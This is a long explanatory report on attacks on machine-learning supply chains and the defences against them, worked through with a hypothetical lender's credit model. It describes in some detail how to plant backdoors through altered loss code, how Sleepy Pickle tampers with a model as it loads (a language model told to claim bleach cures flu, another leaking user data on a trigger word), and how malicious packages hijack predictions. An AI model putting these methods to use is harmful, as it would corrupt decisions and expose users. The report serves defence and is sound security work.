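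The applicant is no more likely to repay than before. If the original model is accurate, about 73 of every 100 such borrowers will default, but the lender expects 48. For people with two late payments, the ratio at which the lender starts to refuse loans has effectively risen from 0.30 to 0.60.

The lender uses the same feature code for training and serving, so the next training job could hide the problem. If that job recomputes every feature from the raw records, all the ratios in the training dataset will be half their true size, and the job will fit a coefficient of about 8 instead of 4. The applicant's risk then returns to 73%, because 8 × 0.275 = 2.2.

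Repairing the feature code alone can introduce new errors. Suppose an engineer finds the bad line and restores the feature code but leaves the new model in place. The model multiplies the correct ratios by 8. An applicant with a ratio of 0.30 and no late payments has a true risk of 27%, but the model's estimate is 55% and the lender refuses the loan. The engineer has to retrain the model and deploy it together with the corrected code.

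An attacker could produce the same wrong approval by changing the model. With a coefficient of 2 and the correct ratio of 0.55, z is again −0.1. An investigator who has only the decision therefore can't tell which component the attacker changed.

### Hidden tasks in training code

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when a model's input contains a chosen trigger. Most early research assumed that the attacker could alter the training data or control the training. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) showed that an attacker could plant a backdoor by altering code alone. The attack is called blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the code as it runs or the finished model, and knows only the task and the general kind of data.

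Training works by repeatedly computing a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are, and adjusting the model's parameters to reduce it. The researchers changed only the code that computes the loss:

1. The code computes the ordinary loss on a batch of training examples.
2. It copies some of the examples, adds the trigger to the copies and gives them the labels the attacker wants.
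3. It computes a second loss on these copies.
4. It returns a weighted sum of the two losses, and the rest of the training code, which is unaltered, adjusts the model to reduce that sum.

The model therefore learns both tasks at once. In symbols, the training code minimises

```
loss = α₀ × (ordinary loss) + α₁ × (hidden loss)
```

If the hidden task's weight, α₁, is too small, the model never learns that task, and if it is too large, the model gets worse at its ordinary one. A blind attacker can't experiment to find the right balance, so the code has to set α₀ and α₁ during training. It computes a gradient for each loss, which describes how the loss changes as the parameters change. It then picks the weights, adding up to 1, that make the weighted sum of the gradients as short as possible. For example, if the gradients are at right angles and have lengths 1 (ordinary) and 3 (hidden), the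 weights are 0.9 and 0.1. A small step then reduces both losses by about the same amount, so the steeper hidden task does not dominate the ordinary one.

The researchers tested the attack on several tasks. In each pair of figures below, the first is for a model without the backdoor and the second for a model with it.

| Ordinary task | Trigger | Hidden task | Accuracy on ordinary task | Accuracy on hidden task |
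|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects in photographs | Pattern of nine pixels | Answer "hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
| Same, starting from a pretrained model | One pixel | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| Same, starting from a pretrained model | A toy in the scene | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
| Read two-digit numbers | Pixel pattern | Add or multiply the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1% → 95% |
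| Count the faces in a photograph | One pixel | Identify four people | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Judge whether a film review is positive | The name "Ed Wood" | Answer "positive" | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

Accuracy on the ordinary task never fell by more than 0.4 percentage points, so the lender's automatic accuracy test would probably pass all of these models.

The image backdoors are less impressive than the 99% figure makes them seem. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that attackers can already fool unaltered image models by adding a suitable pattern to the picture. An attacker who has to alter the input anyway may therefore gain little by also altering the model.

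This objection does not apply to the film reviews, where the trigger is a name that any reviewer might mention, so the attacker never has to tamper with the input. The equivalent at the lender would be a model that approves any application naming a particular employer. The attacker would only need to tell accomplices which employer to write on the form. However, the hidden task was easier with the film reviews, because the ordinary model already classified 53% of the test reviews as positive.

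The lender's two-feature formula above could not learn such an exception, because it consists of three numbers and does not include the employer. A model with a separate coefficient for each employer could, and one built from many decision trees probably could too. As with hiding customer records in a model, the danger is greatest for large networks, such as the film-review model, which had 82 million parameters.

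The attack also slows training and uses more memory, because the code has to process the extra examples. In one test, the researchers reduced this overhead by altering only a tenth of the batches and half the examples in each. The overhead would be hard to notice unless the data scientist knew how long the job normally took. The researchers also found that the tests accompanying three popular PyTorch projects checked the shape of the loss but not its value, so the altered code could have passed them.

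Researchers have since found other uses for altered training code. For example, Chen and Pattabiraman's 2025 membership inference attack also trains the model on a second, hidden task.

### Changing a model as it loads

A pickle file can run code when it is loaded, so an attacker who gets the serving system to load a malicious one can alter the model without waiting for a training job.

*Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in June 2024, describes a technique called Sleepy Pickle. Earlier pickle attacks mostly targeted the machine, but in Sleepy Pickle the code in the file changes the model while Python is loading it. The code can overwrite some of the model's parameters or replace the functions that receive inputs and return predictions. At the lender, either method could reduce the debt-to-income coefficient from 4 to 2 in the serving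 system's memory.

Trail of Bits gave three demonstrations, all with language models:

- The first changed a small part of GPT-2-XL, an older model, so that it would tell users that drinking bleach cures the flu. The added code increased the size of the file by less than 0.1%, and it checked the computer's time zone before deciding whether to act.
- The second recorded the private documents that users submitted. When a later document contained a secret word, the model returned the recorded data as part of its normal answer.
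- The third added malicious links to the model's summaries of web pages.

The second demonstration combines manipulation with theft. The attacker collects the data through the same public interface as everyone else, so a firewall would have no unusual connection to block.

Trail of Bits says that comparing stored copies of the model cannot reveal the change, which exists only in memory. This is true of the parameters, which are still correct in the file, but the file also contains the added code. If the attacker added that code after the lender approved the model, the file would no longer match the hash recorded at approval. If the code was already there, the hash would match. The hash also wouldn't help if the serving program loaded a second malicious pickle, because Trail of Bits notes that a pickle file that isn't a model can still alter a model loaded alongside it.

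PyTorch's weights-only option and the safetensors format both block the straightforward version of the technique. However, the flaws that Digregorio and colleagues found in Keras and Skops would presumably have let a crafted file alter a model in the same way.

A malicious library doesn't need a pickle file at all. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, a 2025 conference paper, describe several ways for a package to attack a model by interfering with other packages' code, as Mithril's package did with pandas:

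- The package replaces the function that produces predictions with one that returns a chosen answer whenever it finds a secret trigger. The model's parameters do not change.
- It replaces a step that prepares the input. In their example, a program that asks for a safe method of shrinking images gets an unsafe one, which lets outsiders submit pictures that look different to the model than to a person.
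- It disables a defence, for example by intercepting the requests that a program sends to a separate service for checking suspicious inputs.

In the lender's case, the second of these could be a package that changes the function that divides debt by income. The third could be a package that reports to the serving system that an applicant has passed a fraud check, when the request for that check never left the machine.

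This extends the 2020 work because the attacker no longer has to wait for a training job or hide anything in the model. The package also does not have to open network connections or start other programs, which are the signs conventional tools look for. However, the examples are short proofs of concept and depend on the attacker knowing which frameworks and libraries the victim uses.

To affect applicants directly, the package also has to be installed where the model runs. If it reached only a data scientist's laptop, it could still falsify the predictions shown there, which might mislead the data scientist into approving a bad model.

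### The ByteDance intern

The best-known reported case of interference with model training involved an insider. In October 2024 ByteDance, which owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who had "maliciously interfered" with model training (Fortune, 2024). According to TechNode (2024), the company said its online operations and other commercial projects were unaffected. It also called online claims of 8,000 affected processors and millions of dollars in losses exaggerated.

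ByteDance told staff in a November notice that the intern had written and altered code in June and July 2024 to attack a team's training jobs, out of dissatisfaction with how the team allocated resources. 申妈的朋友圈's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026) quotes the notice. ByteDance then sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), according to Insurance Journal (2024).

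凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reports that the court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, but rejected both the 8 million yuan claim and ByteDance's request for a public apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026.

That month Tian described the events on a podcast. *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (杨, 2026) quotes Tian as admitting to stopping or freezing another intern's program about five times over roughly ten days, with code written by GPT, but denying that this was "poisoning". In a Bloomberg interview relayed by 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), Tian called it a "vigilante act" to free computing resources for other researchers.

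Former colleagues soon published a report that alleges much more. According to the summary in Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026), training faults began in March 2024 in a small image-generation project that used fewer than 100 processors. They stopped only when the project's lead downloaded a fresh copy of the text encoder, which converts text into numbers for another model. Faults then appeared in Goku, a much larger video-generation project. On 30 July an engineer found altered PyTorch data-loading code on one of the project's machines. According to the machine's logs, only its owners and Tian had logged in.

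Three people signed the report, and 凤凰网科技 found that two of them were joint first authors of the Goku project. This makes the report more credible, but they are also parties to the dispute. 快科技's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026) warns that the allegations come from only one side, and as of mid-October Tian had not publicly responded to the technical details.

The two versions describe different kinds of attack. Stopping a colleague's job is an attack on availability, which wastes time and computing power but doesn't produce an altered model. Changing the code that loads training data would be manipulation of training. The first alleged incident is harder to classify because reports of it differ. 快科技 says someone altered the encoder's stored parameters, which would be a change to a model, whereas Z Finance describes damage to the features computed with the encoder, which would be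 a change to training data. In its notice, ByteDance mentions altered code, as the colleagues do, but dates the interference to June and July only. Tian's admission establishes that an insider interfered with training, but not that anyone altered a model or its data.

The case is also weak evidence about malicious libraries, because Tian was already inside the company. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) compares the case to a bank robbery by one of the bank's own employees. Still, altered PyTorch files on a training machine would have the same effect whether a colleague or a malicious package put them there.

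If the colleagues' account is accurate, it also suggests that manipulation can go unexplained for months. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts to find the cause of the Goku faults, and suspected the hardware and the network, among other things. The discovery came more than four months after the first faults, even though the training jobs kept failing. If someone had altered the training so that the jobs finished normally but produced a slightly wrong model, the engineers would have had no failures to investigate.

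### Why the known library attacks took credentials

There appears to be no confirmed public case of an outsider using a malicious library to alter a model's training or predictions. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the real supply-chain attacks on machine learning frameworks had all targeted the operating system. The 2026 attacks on LiteLLM and telnyx follow the same pattern, since their malware collected credentials and files.

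One explanation is that stealing credentials is easier and pays better. The same code can search any machine for passwords, so the attacker doesn't need to know who will install the package. Altering the lender's feature code requires knowing what the features are, where the code is and how the lender makes decisions. (Blind backdoors require less knowledge, but the attacker still has to know the task and choose a useful trigger.)

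An attacker also needs a way to profit from manipulation. Halving everyone's debt-to-income ratio mostly helps strangers get loans, so the attacker would need accomplices who apply for loans and don't repay them. Twenty accomplices who each borrow $15,000 would bring in $300,000, but they would all need believable identities and credit histories, and the scheme could take months. By contrast, a thief can test a stolen cloud key within a day and then sell it.

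Attackers manipulate systems when they can profit immediately. The Bybit thieves used stolen login tokens to alter a website's code, so credential theft and manipulation can be two stages of one attack. The October LiteLLM malware could also fetch more code, so its operator could have gone beyond stealing credentials.

The other explanation is that manipulation happens but nobody notices it. Suppose the lender makes 10,000 loans a year and 5% of borrowers default. It expects 500 defaults, but chance alone will typically move the total by about 22 in either direction (the square root of 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95). The twenty accomplices' loans would not stand out from that variation. Using a stolen credential, by contrast, often leaves a record, and security companies search new packages for code that collects passwords.

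The absence of known cases is some evidence that manipulation is rare, but it doesn't prove that none has occurred. If 20 organisations had suffered such an attack and each had a 10% chance of discovering and publishing it, the probability of no public cases would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With 50 organisations it would be about 0.5%. The 10% is a guess, and a lower figure would make a larger number of hidden cases plausible.

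The attackers' incentives probably explain most of the pattern. The people behind the March campaign had credentials from thousands of organisations and an obvious way to profit from them, so they had little reason to spend months on one lender's model. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an employee with a grudge or to a fraud ring that already has borrowers.

Defences against theft could also give attackers more reason to alter models. Trail of Bits observes that isolation and firewalls often limit what a malicious pickle can do to the machine that loads it, and presents altering the model as a more reliable alternative. If a lender removes saved credentials from its workstations and blocks unneeded connections, attackers gain less from theft, but an attacker whose code still runs in the training or serving system could alter the model without those credentials or connections.

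## Checking packages and model files before they run

Most of the attacks described so far begin when someone installs a package or opens a file. The easiest way for the lender to stop them is to refuse unsafe packages and files, if it can identify them. Several kinds of check can help, and passing each one means something different.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
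| Vulnerability list | Nobody has listed a problem with this version | The problem is new |
| Component inventory | The lender has no record of installing this version | The inventory is incomplete or out of date |
| Static code analysis | The code matches no pattern that the tool treats as suspicious | The hostile code looks ordinary |
| Test run in isolation | The code did nothing harmful during the test | It acts only under other conditions |
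| Model-file scan | Loading the file seems to run only the steps that rebuild a model | The scanner misread the file, or the model is bad |
| Pinned version and hash | The file is identical to one the lender chose earlier | The earlier choice was bad |
| Signed provenance | A particular person or build system produced the file | An attacker controlled that build system |

### Vulnerability lists and component inventories

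An audit tool compares the package versions on a machine with a vulnerability list, which records known flaws and malicious releases, and reports any matches. This works well for old flaws, but a malicious release may do its damage before anyone lists it. *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (Schaumann, 2026) brought the full advisory for LiteLLM's March releases to a security mailing list on 25 March, the day after PyPI had quarantined them. A data scientist who installed one of those releases and ran an audit a minute later would probably have seen a clean result.

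The late entry is still useful, because the lender can learn from it what to look for. The lender can then check a component inventory, or software bill of materials, which lists every package and version on a machine or in a program, including indirect dependencies. Organisations without an inventory had more work to do after the March attack. LiteLLM published user-contributed scripts that search the logs of automated builds for the two malicious versions, but they don't cover laptops.

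The lender's inventory should record which package versions were installed in the past as well as those installed now. If someone installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 on 24 March and went back to version 1.82.6 the next day, an inventory taken on the 26th without that history would show only the safe version, but the attacker would still have the credentials. The inventory should also be based on what is installed on each machine rather than on a project's list of requirements, since data scientists often install packages from a notebook cell without updating that list.

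### Scanning package code

Static analysis examines code without running it. The simplest tools search for fixed patterns, such as code that reads saved passwords and then opens a network connection. Others count hundreds of features and use a trained model to convert them to a score. The user chooses the score that triggers an alert, and a lower threshold catches more malware but also causes more false alarms.

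In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) built a detector of the second kind. They trained and tested it on MalwareBench, a collection of 3,190 malicious and 3,368 harmless Python packages. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless packages, it caught 95% of the malicious ones. GuardDog, which uses fixed rules, caught under 7% at the same false positive rate.

The researchers then collected 122,398 new releases from PyPI over 80 days in late 2024, of which 354 were malicious. At the same 1% setting, the detector caught 242 of these (68%) and raised 1,210 false alarms. The true detection rate may be lower, because the researchers identified malicious releases from public databases and by reviewing what their detectors had flagged. A malicious release that both methods missed would count as harmless.

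A second trial in spring 2025 used a detector retrained with data from the first. Over 37 days, the trial covered 91,949 releases, 216 of them malicious.

| False positive rate allowed | Malicious releases caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that were malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 77 (36%) | 35 | 69% |
| 0.1% | 92 (43%) | 81 | 53% |
| 1% | 180 (83%) | 781 | 19% |
| 10% | 196 (91%) | 9,152 | 2% |
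| 30% | 208 (96%) | 27,478 | 0.8% |

PyPI needs one of the stricter settings. Its maintainers told earlier researchers they had about 20 minutes a week for this work, and they had already abandoned a scanning pilot because of false alarms. At the 0.1% setting, false alarms would take about 15 minutes a week, but the detector would miss more than half of the malicious releases.

*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports that existing PyPI detectors have false positive rates of 15–30% and produce more than 4,000 false alerts a week. These figures are consistent, since PyPI received about 17,400 releases a week during the second trial, and 4,000 is 23% of that. Analysts who face so many alerts tend to turn the tool off or make it more permissive.

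*MalGuard* (2025) describes a detector with far fewer false alarms. The detector flagged 144 of 64,348 packages uploaded over about five weeks, and reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious. Most of the 31 false alarms were test projects, and six were pranks. The reviewers examined only the flagged packages, so the number of malicious packages the detector missed is unknown.

Attackers can also disguise their code. When Montaruli and colleagues rewrote the malicious packages in their test set to hide what the code did, detection fell from 95% to 24%. Training the detector on similar examples raised it to 87%. Of the 92 packages caught at the 0.1% setting, only 35 had their malicious code in the installation script, so a scanner that reads only that script would miss most of them.

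None of these trials shows how well a detector finds a hijacked release of a trusted library, which is the lender's most worrying case. Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages that often contain little else, whereas a hijacked library is mostly genuine code with a small malicious addition. Scanning only the changes since the previous release would probably help, because the addition would make up a larger share of the scanned code.

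### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that 1 in 5,000 releases is malicious, and that a detector catches 95% of malicious releases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. For a million releases:

```
malicious releases flagged = 0.95 × 200     =    190
harmless releases flagged  = 0.01 × 999,800 =  9,998
all alerts                                  = 10,188

share of alerts that are malicious = 190 / 10,188 ≈ 1.9%
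```

An analyst would have to investigate about 54 alerts to find one malicious release. Although the detector is decent, harmless releases are so much more common than malicious ones that wrongly flagging 1% of them produces far more false alerts than correct ones. Catching every malicious release would add only 10 correct alerts. Halving the false positive rate would raise the share of correct alerts to about 3.7%.

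Malicious releases were more common than this in the two PyPI trials, at roughly 1 in 350 and 1 in 430. They are presumably much rarer among the established libraries the lender uses, but the lender doesn't have to scan all of PyPI.

Montaruli and colleagues tried this narrower task with a multinational software company, which gave them a list of 584 Python packages its products used. These packages had 1,596 releases in 37 days. The researchers used the threshold that had flagged 10% of harmless releases across PyPI, and the detector raised 46 false alarms, or about 1.2 a day. That is 2.9% of the releases rather than 10%, perhaps because established packages look less suspicious than the average upload. The lender could easily review that many alarms. But no attack hit any of the company's packages during the trial, so the trial doesn't show whether the detector would have caught one.

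### Running code in isolation

The lender can also run a package or model on an isolated machine that holds no real data or credentials, and record which files it opens, which programs it starts and which addresses it contacts. A record of it trying to steal data or credentials is much better evidence that it is malicious than a suspicious line of code.

The test covers only what happens while it runs. In LiteLLM 1.82.7, for example, the malware ran only when a program imported the proxy server, so a test that imported just the main library would have recorded nothing unusual.

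The records are also hard to interpret. Ali and Case (2026) explain in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* that a single command to load a PyTorch model can produce thousands of requests to the operating system, most of which come from PyTorch and other software. Their tool, ModelShield, labels each request with the loading or prediction step that caused it. It then compares the sequence with 195 attack patterns, such as reading a login key and sending data to an outside address.

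They tested it on 252 harmless and 84 malicious model files that other researchers had collected. It raised no false alarms but caught only 47 of the malicious files (56%). Of the 37 it missed:

- 23 ran without doing anything harmful, and 16 of these only printed text.
- 9 needed Windows or a package that the test machine lacked.
- 4 contained mistakes or referred to missing files, and failed before they did anything.
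- 1 was harmless, and the collection had mislabelled it.

Ali and Case point out that ModelShield flagged every malicious pattern it encountered. This is a fair defence of the tool, but the lender should still worry about the second group, because a file that attacks only Windows would pass a test on a Linux machine and could then run on a data scientist's Windows laptop. The lender also has good reason to reject a model file that runs a hidden command to print text, since whoever added that command could have added a worse one.

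### Scanning model files

A model-file scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them, and usually checks the functions they name against a list of dangerous or safe ones. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared its own scanner with three others on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. Ali and Case tested the same three, along with other tools. About a third of the files in the *DITTO* test came from the collection that Ali and Case used, so the results are not fully independent.

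| Tool | Malicious files caught (of 84), Ali and Case | False alarms (of 252), Ali and Case | Files scanned (of 1,051), Qin and colleagues | Malicious files missed, among those scanned | False alarm rate, among those scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 833 | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 1,033 | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 1,039 | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | | | |
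| PickleBall | 84 | 51 | | | |
| DITTO | | | 1,051 | 0% | 0.7% |

(PickleBall is a restricted loader. It refuses to load a file that uses any function outside an approved list, so its false alarms are harmless models that would not load.)

Fickling caught 2 of 84 malicious files in one test and nearly all the malicious files in the other. Ali and Case report that Fickling could not read PyTorch's archive format in their test. PickleScan's false alarm rate was 6% in one test and 29% in the other. The lender should therefore try a scanner on its own model files before relying on either set of figures.

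The ModelScan figures also understate how many malicious files it failed to flag, because Qin and colleagues did not count unscanned files as misses. ModelScan wrongly passed seven malicious files, and its miss rate of 8.4% implies that it scanned 83 of the 92. It therefore failed to flag 16, or 17%. The nine unscanned files endanger the lender only if it accepts files that its scanner can't read, so the safe policy is to refuse such files.

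Many false alarms arise because harmless and malicious files use the same functions. ModelScan and PickleScan both flag `getattr`, a standard Python function that looks up part of an object. Attackers can misuse it, but a popular family of image models needs it to rebuild one component. DITTO traces how the file would use each function, without running the dangerous steps, and then uses a language model to check whether the trace looks like an attack.

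DITTO performed very well on a benchmark its developers built, but its accuracy depended on the language model. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it caught all 92 malicious files and raised about seven false alarms per run. With GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 of the malicious files, and with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes. In 7 of 20 false alarms the researchers examined, the language model's explanation described harmless behaviour but its verdict was "likely malicious".

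Ali and Case also ran ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded to three sites between late March and early May 2026. They confirmed 41 as malicious, all on Hugging Face. ModelScan caught 29% of these, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. The comparison favours ModelShield because it includes only malicious models that ModelShield found.

A fairer test used 10,000 of the models. The four scanners together flagged 565, of which only 8 (1.4%) were malicious, close to the 1.9% in the worked example above. ModelShield detected 5 of the 8. The lender could combine the two methods by scanning every file and running only the flagged ones in isolation. At ModelShield's average of about 18 seconds per model, 565 files would take less than three hours. Someone would still have to decide what to do with flagged files that did nothing suspicious when run.

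One of the 41 models gave an attacker remote control of any machine that loaded it. People downloaded it 108 times in three days while Hugging Face's scanners reported nothing. It was disguised as a language model that should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but the file was about 10 kilobytes, so a simple size check would have exposed it.

A "safe" or "unsafe" label on a model-sharing site is weak evidence. Digregorio and colleagues found a site that labelled files "Safe" even though none of its scanners supported their format. Qin and colleagues found 21 popular files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", but classed all of them as harmless.

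The lender could avoid much of this work by refusing pickle files from outside. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle-based models in 9.3% of them. A ban would therefore rule out few of these repositories, although those include models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The lender would still need to keep the libraries that load models up to date, since some of them have run code from files in safer formats. A ban also would not reveal a model whose parameters someone had altered.

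### Pinned versions and hashes

Pinning means requiring an exact version of a package, such as pandas 2.3.3, instead of accepting the newest. A lock file pins every indirect dependency as well, and can record a cryptographic hash of each file. The installer hashes each download and stops if the result differs from the recorded hash. For the lender's default model, the lock file would cover all eleven packages.

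According to LiteLLM, its official Docker image was not affected by the March attack because the image's build pinned its dependencies. The build job that ran the hijacked Trivy scanner did not pin the scanner's version, and JFrog found that it did not verify a checksum either.

A matching hash shows only that two files are identical. StepSecurity, a security company, found that the malicious startup file in LiteLLM 1.82.8 had a valid hash in the package's own list of contents. Whoever builds a package also produces that list. A hash is useful when it comes from a source that the attacker doesn't control, such as a lock file written before the attack. The hashes that LiteLLM published afterwards for 20 earlier releases are better still, because staff had compared each release with the source code and searched it for traces of the malware.

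A lock file is most vulnerable when someone updates it. If a data scientist at the lender had updated one at 11:00 UTC on 24 March, it would have recorded the hash of a malicious file. Colleagues who used the lock file would then have installed that file, and the hash would have matched every time. If the lender kept its own copies of packages, colleagues could have continued installing the file after PyPI removed the release.

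### Is a validly signed release safe?

A digital signature lets anyone check that the holder of a particular private key approved a file and that nobody has changed the file since. Traditional signing requires the developer to protect that key for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids this:

1. The build system proves its identity to Sigstore, for example as the release workflow of a particular GitHub repository.
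2. Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a new key and expires within minutes.
3. The build system signs the file and discards the key.
4. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, where the project can look for signatures it did not expect.

PyPI attestations use this system. An attestation is a signed statement that contains a package file's name and hash, and the certificate identifies the repository and workflow that published the file. PyPI verifies the attestation at upload and displays it with the file. The user still has to know which repository to expect, because an attacker who registers a lookalike package can produce a valid signature for it from their own repository.

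Model signing applies the same idea to models, which often consist of several files. The signing tool computes a hash for each file and signs the whole list, so a check fails even if someone changes only a settings file. Like a hash recorded at approval, the signature would let the lender's serving system refuse a model that an attacker had swapped in storage. It would not reveal that someone had tampered with the training data.

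People may conclude from all this that a validly signed release is safe. That argument needs at least two premises:

1. The project's own pipeline built the release.
2. The pipeline built what the maintainers intended.

Attackers uploaded LiteLLM's malicious March releases directly to PyPI with a stolen credential, bypassing the project's official pipeline. A signature check can catch this kind of attack if the project signs all its releases and users refuse unsigned ones. LiteLLM began signing its Docker images only after the attack, and Dholakia and Jaff gave protection against stolen publishing credentials as one reason.

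The October release had a genuine signature because the attacker had redirected LiteLLM's own pipeline to a malicious repository, and the pipeline signed the result as usual. LiteLLM says that in November it stopped signing releases with a stored key and switched to Sigstore's short-lived keys. This prevents a thief from copying a stored key, but it would not have stopped the October attacker, who used the pipeline itself to sign the release.

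The argument also assumes that the code the maintainers meant to release had no serious flaws. LiteLLM learned through a bug bounty programme that versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 of its proxy server let attackers insert commands into its database queries. All but the hijacked versions were genuine releases, so signatures on them would have been correct despite the flaw.

Comparing a release with its public source code can test the second premise. Singh did this for the October release and found that its source archive matched a public version of the code except for five edited files. Four of the edits were harmless and also appeared in genuine LiteLLM releases, so requiring an exact match would have rejected the genuine releases too. The fifth edit contained the attacker's line. The folder of malicious files appeared only in the wheels, not in the source archive, so the comparison should also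 cover the file that users will install.

### Waiting before installing a new release

The lender can't compare every release of every package this way, but outside researchers often examine suspicious releases of popular packages within hours. The lender can benefit from their work by waiting before installing new releases.

Suppose that each of the lender's 200 workstations fetches the latest version of a library once every 10 days (240 hours), at a random time. If a malicious release is available for two hours, roughly as long as LiteLLM's was in October, each machine has a 2/240 chance of fetching it. The probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 2/240)²⁰⁰, or about 81%, and on average 1.7 machines would be affected. Cleaning up afterwards may be too late, since Martin reports that the October attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours of the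 upload.

If the lender's installers ignored every release less than three days old, none of its machines would have downloaded that release. The same rule would have blocked the March releases of LiteLLM and telnyx, which PyPI removed within four hours. It might not have stopped torchtriton, which was available for up to five days, or the malicious model that went undetected on Hugging Face for three days. The rule would also need to cover indirect dependencies, since some victims installed LiteLLM as a dependency of another package.

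Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* argues strongly for such a delay, and describes installing the newest release automatically as "automating your own breach". A delay works only if somebody else finds the problem in the meantime. Researchers who scan new uploads don't have to wait for victims, so a delay would keep much of its value even if most organisations adopted one. However, the person who discovered the March attack had installed LiteLLM without meaning to, and the discovery might have come later if everyone had waited three days.

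The main drawback of the waiting period is that security fixes also arrive three days late. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) warn in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* that attackers with AI agents can immediately use a public fix to work out how to exploit the flaw it repairs. The company behind LiteLLM now gives some organisations the fixes for its most severe flaws before publishing them. For everyone else, the danger and the waiting period both begin when the fix is published.

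LiteLLM's security announcements from spring 2026 point users to three stable releases, 1.83.0, 1.83.7 and 1.84.0. A lender that waited three days before installing each one would have gone about nine extra days in total without those fixes. Most of the flaws were in the proxy server, so they matter less on a laptop that uses LiteLLM only as a library. The median gap between a flaw's publication and its exploitation is 80 days, which suggests that a short delay normally adds little risk, although attackers exploited half of those flaws in less than 80 days.

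A three-day wait therefore seems a sensible default for workstations, with exceptions for urgent fixes to software that outsiders can reach. Someone should compare each exempted release with the previous version before installing it. The lender should also base the exception on an independent advisory rather than the package's release notes, because an attacker who can publish a malicious release can also describe it as an urgent security fix.

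## Detecting a compromise on the workstation and in its accounts

Even with good scanners and a waiting period, some hostile code will probably run on one of the lender's workstations eventually. It can copy every saved credential within seconds, so the lender will rarely notice in time to prevent the theft. If the lender finds out quickly, it can still stop the attacker from using the stolen credentials.

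### Known traces and unusual behaviour

An *indicator of compromise* is a known trace of a specific attack, such as a file name, file hash or web domain. For the March attack, LiteLLM listed a startup file called `litellm_init.pth` and two domains with names similar to LiteLLM and the security company Checkmarx. A workstation with that file almost certainly received the malware.

Indicators become available only after somebody has analysed the attack, and early lists can be incomplete. LiteLLM added the Checkmarx lookalike to its list on 26 March, two days after the malicious releases. Its scripts for searching automated builds covered only 08:00 to 12:44 UTC by default, although LiteLLM advised treating installations up to 16:00 as suspect.

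Attackers can also easily change file names and domains. A search for the March indicators would have missed the October malware's file, `cook.pth`, and its domain, which was registered eight days before the attack, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*.

*Behavioural detection* looks for unusual activity, whatever its source. For example, a rule that reports any new Python startup file would have covered LiteLLM 1.82.8 in March and 1.107.0 in October without needing either file's name. MITRE, a US nonprofit that catalogues attack techniques, lists the use of such files as "Python Startup Hooks", a category Snyk applies to the March malware. However, ordinary work also sets off behavioural rules.

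| Evidence | Ordinary causes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| New Python startup file | Some packaging tools install one | Code that runs only on import |
| Unexpected child process | Notebooks and parallel computations | Code that stays inside the user's own process |
| Read of a credential file | Opening the data store | Secrets held in memory or environment variables |
| Unfamiliar network destination | New packages and datasets | Data sent through a familiar site |
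| Use of a decoy credential | Almost none | A thief who copies the decoy but never tries it |
| Login from a new place | Travel and new cloud machines | Anything done from the workstation itself |

Startup files are probably the easiest of these to monitor. A few legitimate ones contain code, including one from setuptools, a standard packaging tool. But the lender can list the files in its normal environment and investigate any additions.

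Child processes are harder to judge because one Python process often starts another for legitimate reasons, such as when joblib spreads work over several processors. Gurucul's *Xinference PyPI Supply Chain Attack* describes how importing a malicious version of xinference started a second, hidden Python process. The malware gathered credentials, packed its output into an archive, uploaded the archive with a standard command-line tool and deleted its temporary files. An import that ends with an upload is much less common than one Python process starting another. The lender should send its process logs to another machine immediately, since malware that deletes its own files could delete local logs too.

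Security Arsenal, a security vendor, published a rule in April 2026 that flags Python when it reads cloud passwords, login keys and similar files "outside of expected application context". That context is hard to define, because a data scientist's Python process reads a cloud password whenever it opens the data store. The rule also covers only Windows. The October malware collected the environment variables of every process it could read, which doesn't involve opening a credential file.

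Network logs can show that a workstation contacted a strange domain, but often not what it sent. The October malware encrypted the stolen data, so even a full recording of the traffic would not reveal which passwords it contained. The malware's backdoor also got its server's address from a file on GitHub, which data scientists use every day. Trend Micro says the attackers chose the Checkmarx lookalike domain in March to get past lists of approved domains. A list that required exact names would have blocked it, but a person skimming the logs could easily have mistaken it for the real company's domain.

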